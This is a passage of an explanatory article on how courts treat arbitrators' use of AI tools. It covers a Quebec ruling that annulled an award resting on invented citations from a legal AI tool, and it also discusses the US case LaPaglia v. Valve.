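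The judgment allows arbitrators to use research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations, and to consult colleagues. Using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself. But the arbitrator must remain responsible for writing the reasons and may not hand that task to another person or a program. Sheehan gave four grounds for this rule: the parties choose an arbitrator for that person's judgement, deliberations must stay secret, the public must be able to trust arbitration, and decision-makers often discover that a first impression was mistaken by writing out their reasons. The last ground applies to any review of a model's draft, because a reviewer who starts with finished reasons skips the work that might have exposed a bad decision.

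Sheehan inferred from the false authorities that the arbitrator had probably delegated his decision. But Mayer Brown reports that the arbitrator told the *Global Arbitration Review* he had drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, and had not checked them. The invented citations are consistent with both accounts. If the arbitrator's account is true, a person made the judgement and the errors entered only at the end, when a few minutes in a legal database would have caught them.

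The court's limit on AI use therefore depends on both the role of the model's output and who wrote the first draft. Sheehan left open the possibility that an award could stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important point. A court would weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award. Here the false authorities supported the central argument, and a party could reasonably believe the arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had looked for them. Gowling WLG, a law firm, stresses that every authority in his analysis was either invented or irrelevant, which made the case unusually clear.

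### Errors that leave no trace

The losing side in Quebec could prove its point because anyone can check whether a citation leads to the right document. If the arbitrator had instead adopted a model's verdict on who should win without reading the file, and cited only real cases, the award might have been just as unreliable, but a court that can't review the merits would have had little reason to annul it. According to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, it is hard to tell whether an arbitrator relied too much on AI unless there is something as obvious as a hallucination.

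In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a US case described in Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, the losing party tried to show that the arbitrator had misused AI. He alleged that the arbitrator had discussed using ChatGPT to write an article, wanted to finish before a trip, and issued a 29-page award soon after the final briefs. He also alleged that the award mentioned facts nobody had presented. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the allegations. Most of these signs would also fit an arbitrator who works quickly. The unsupported facts would be stronger evidence of an error, because the parties could check them against the record, but they wouldn't prove whether a person or a model made it.
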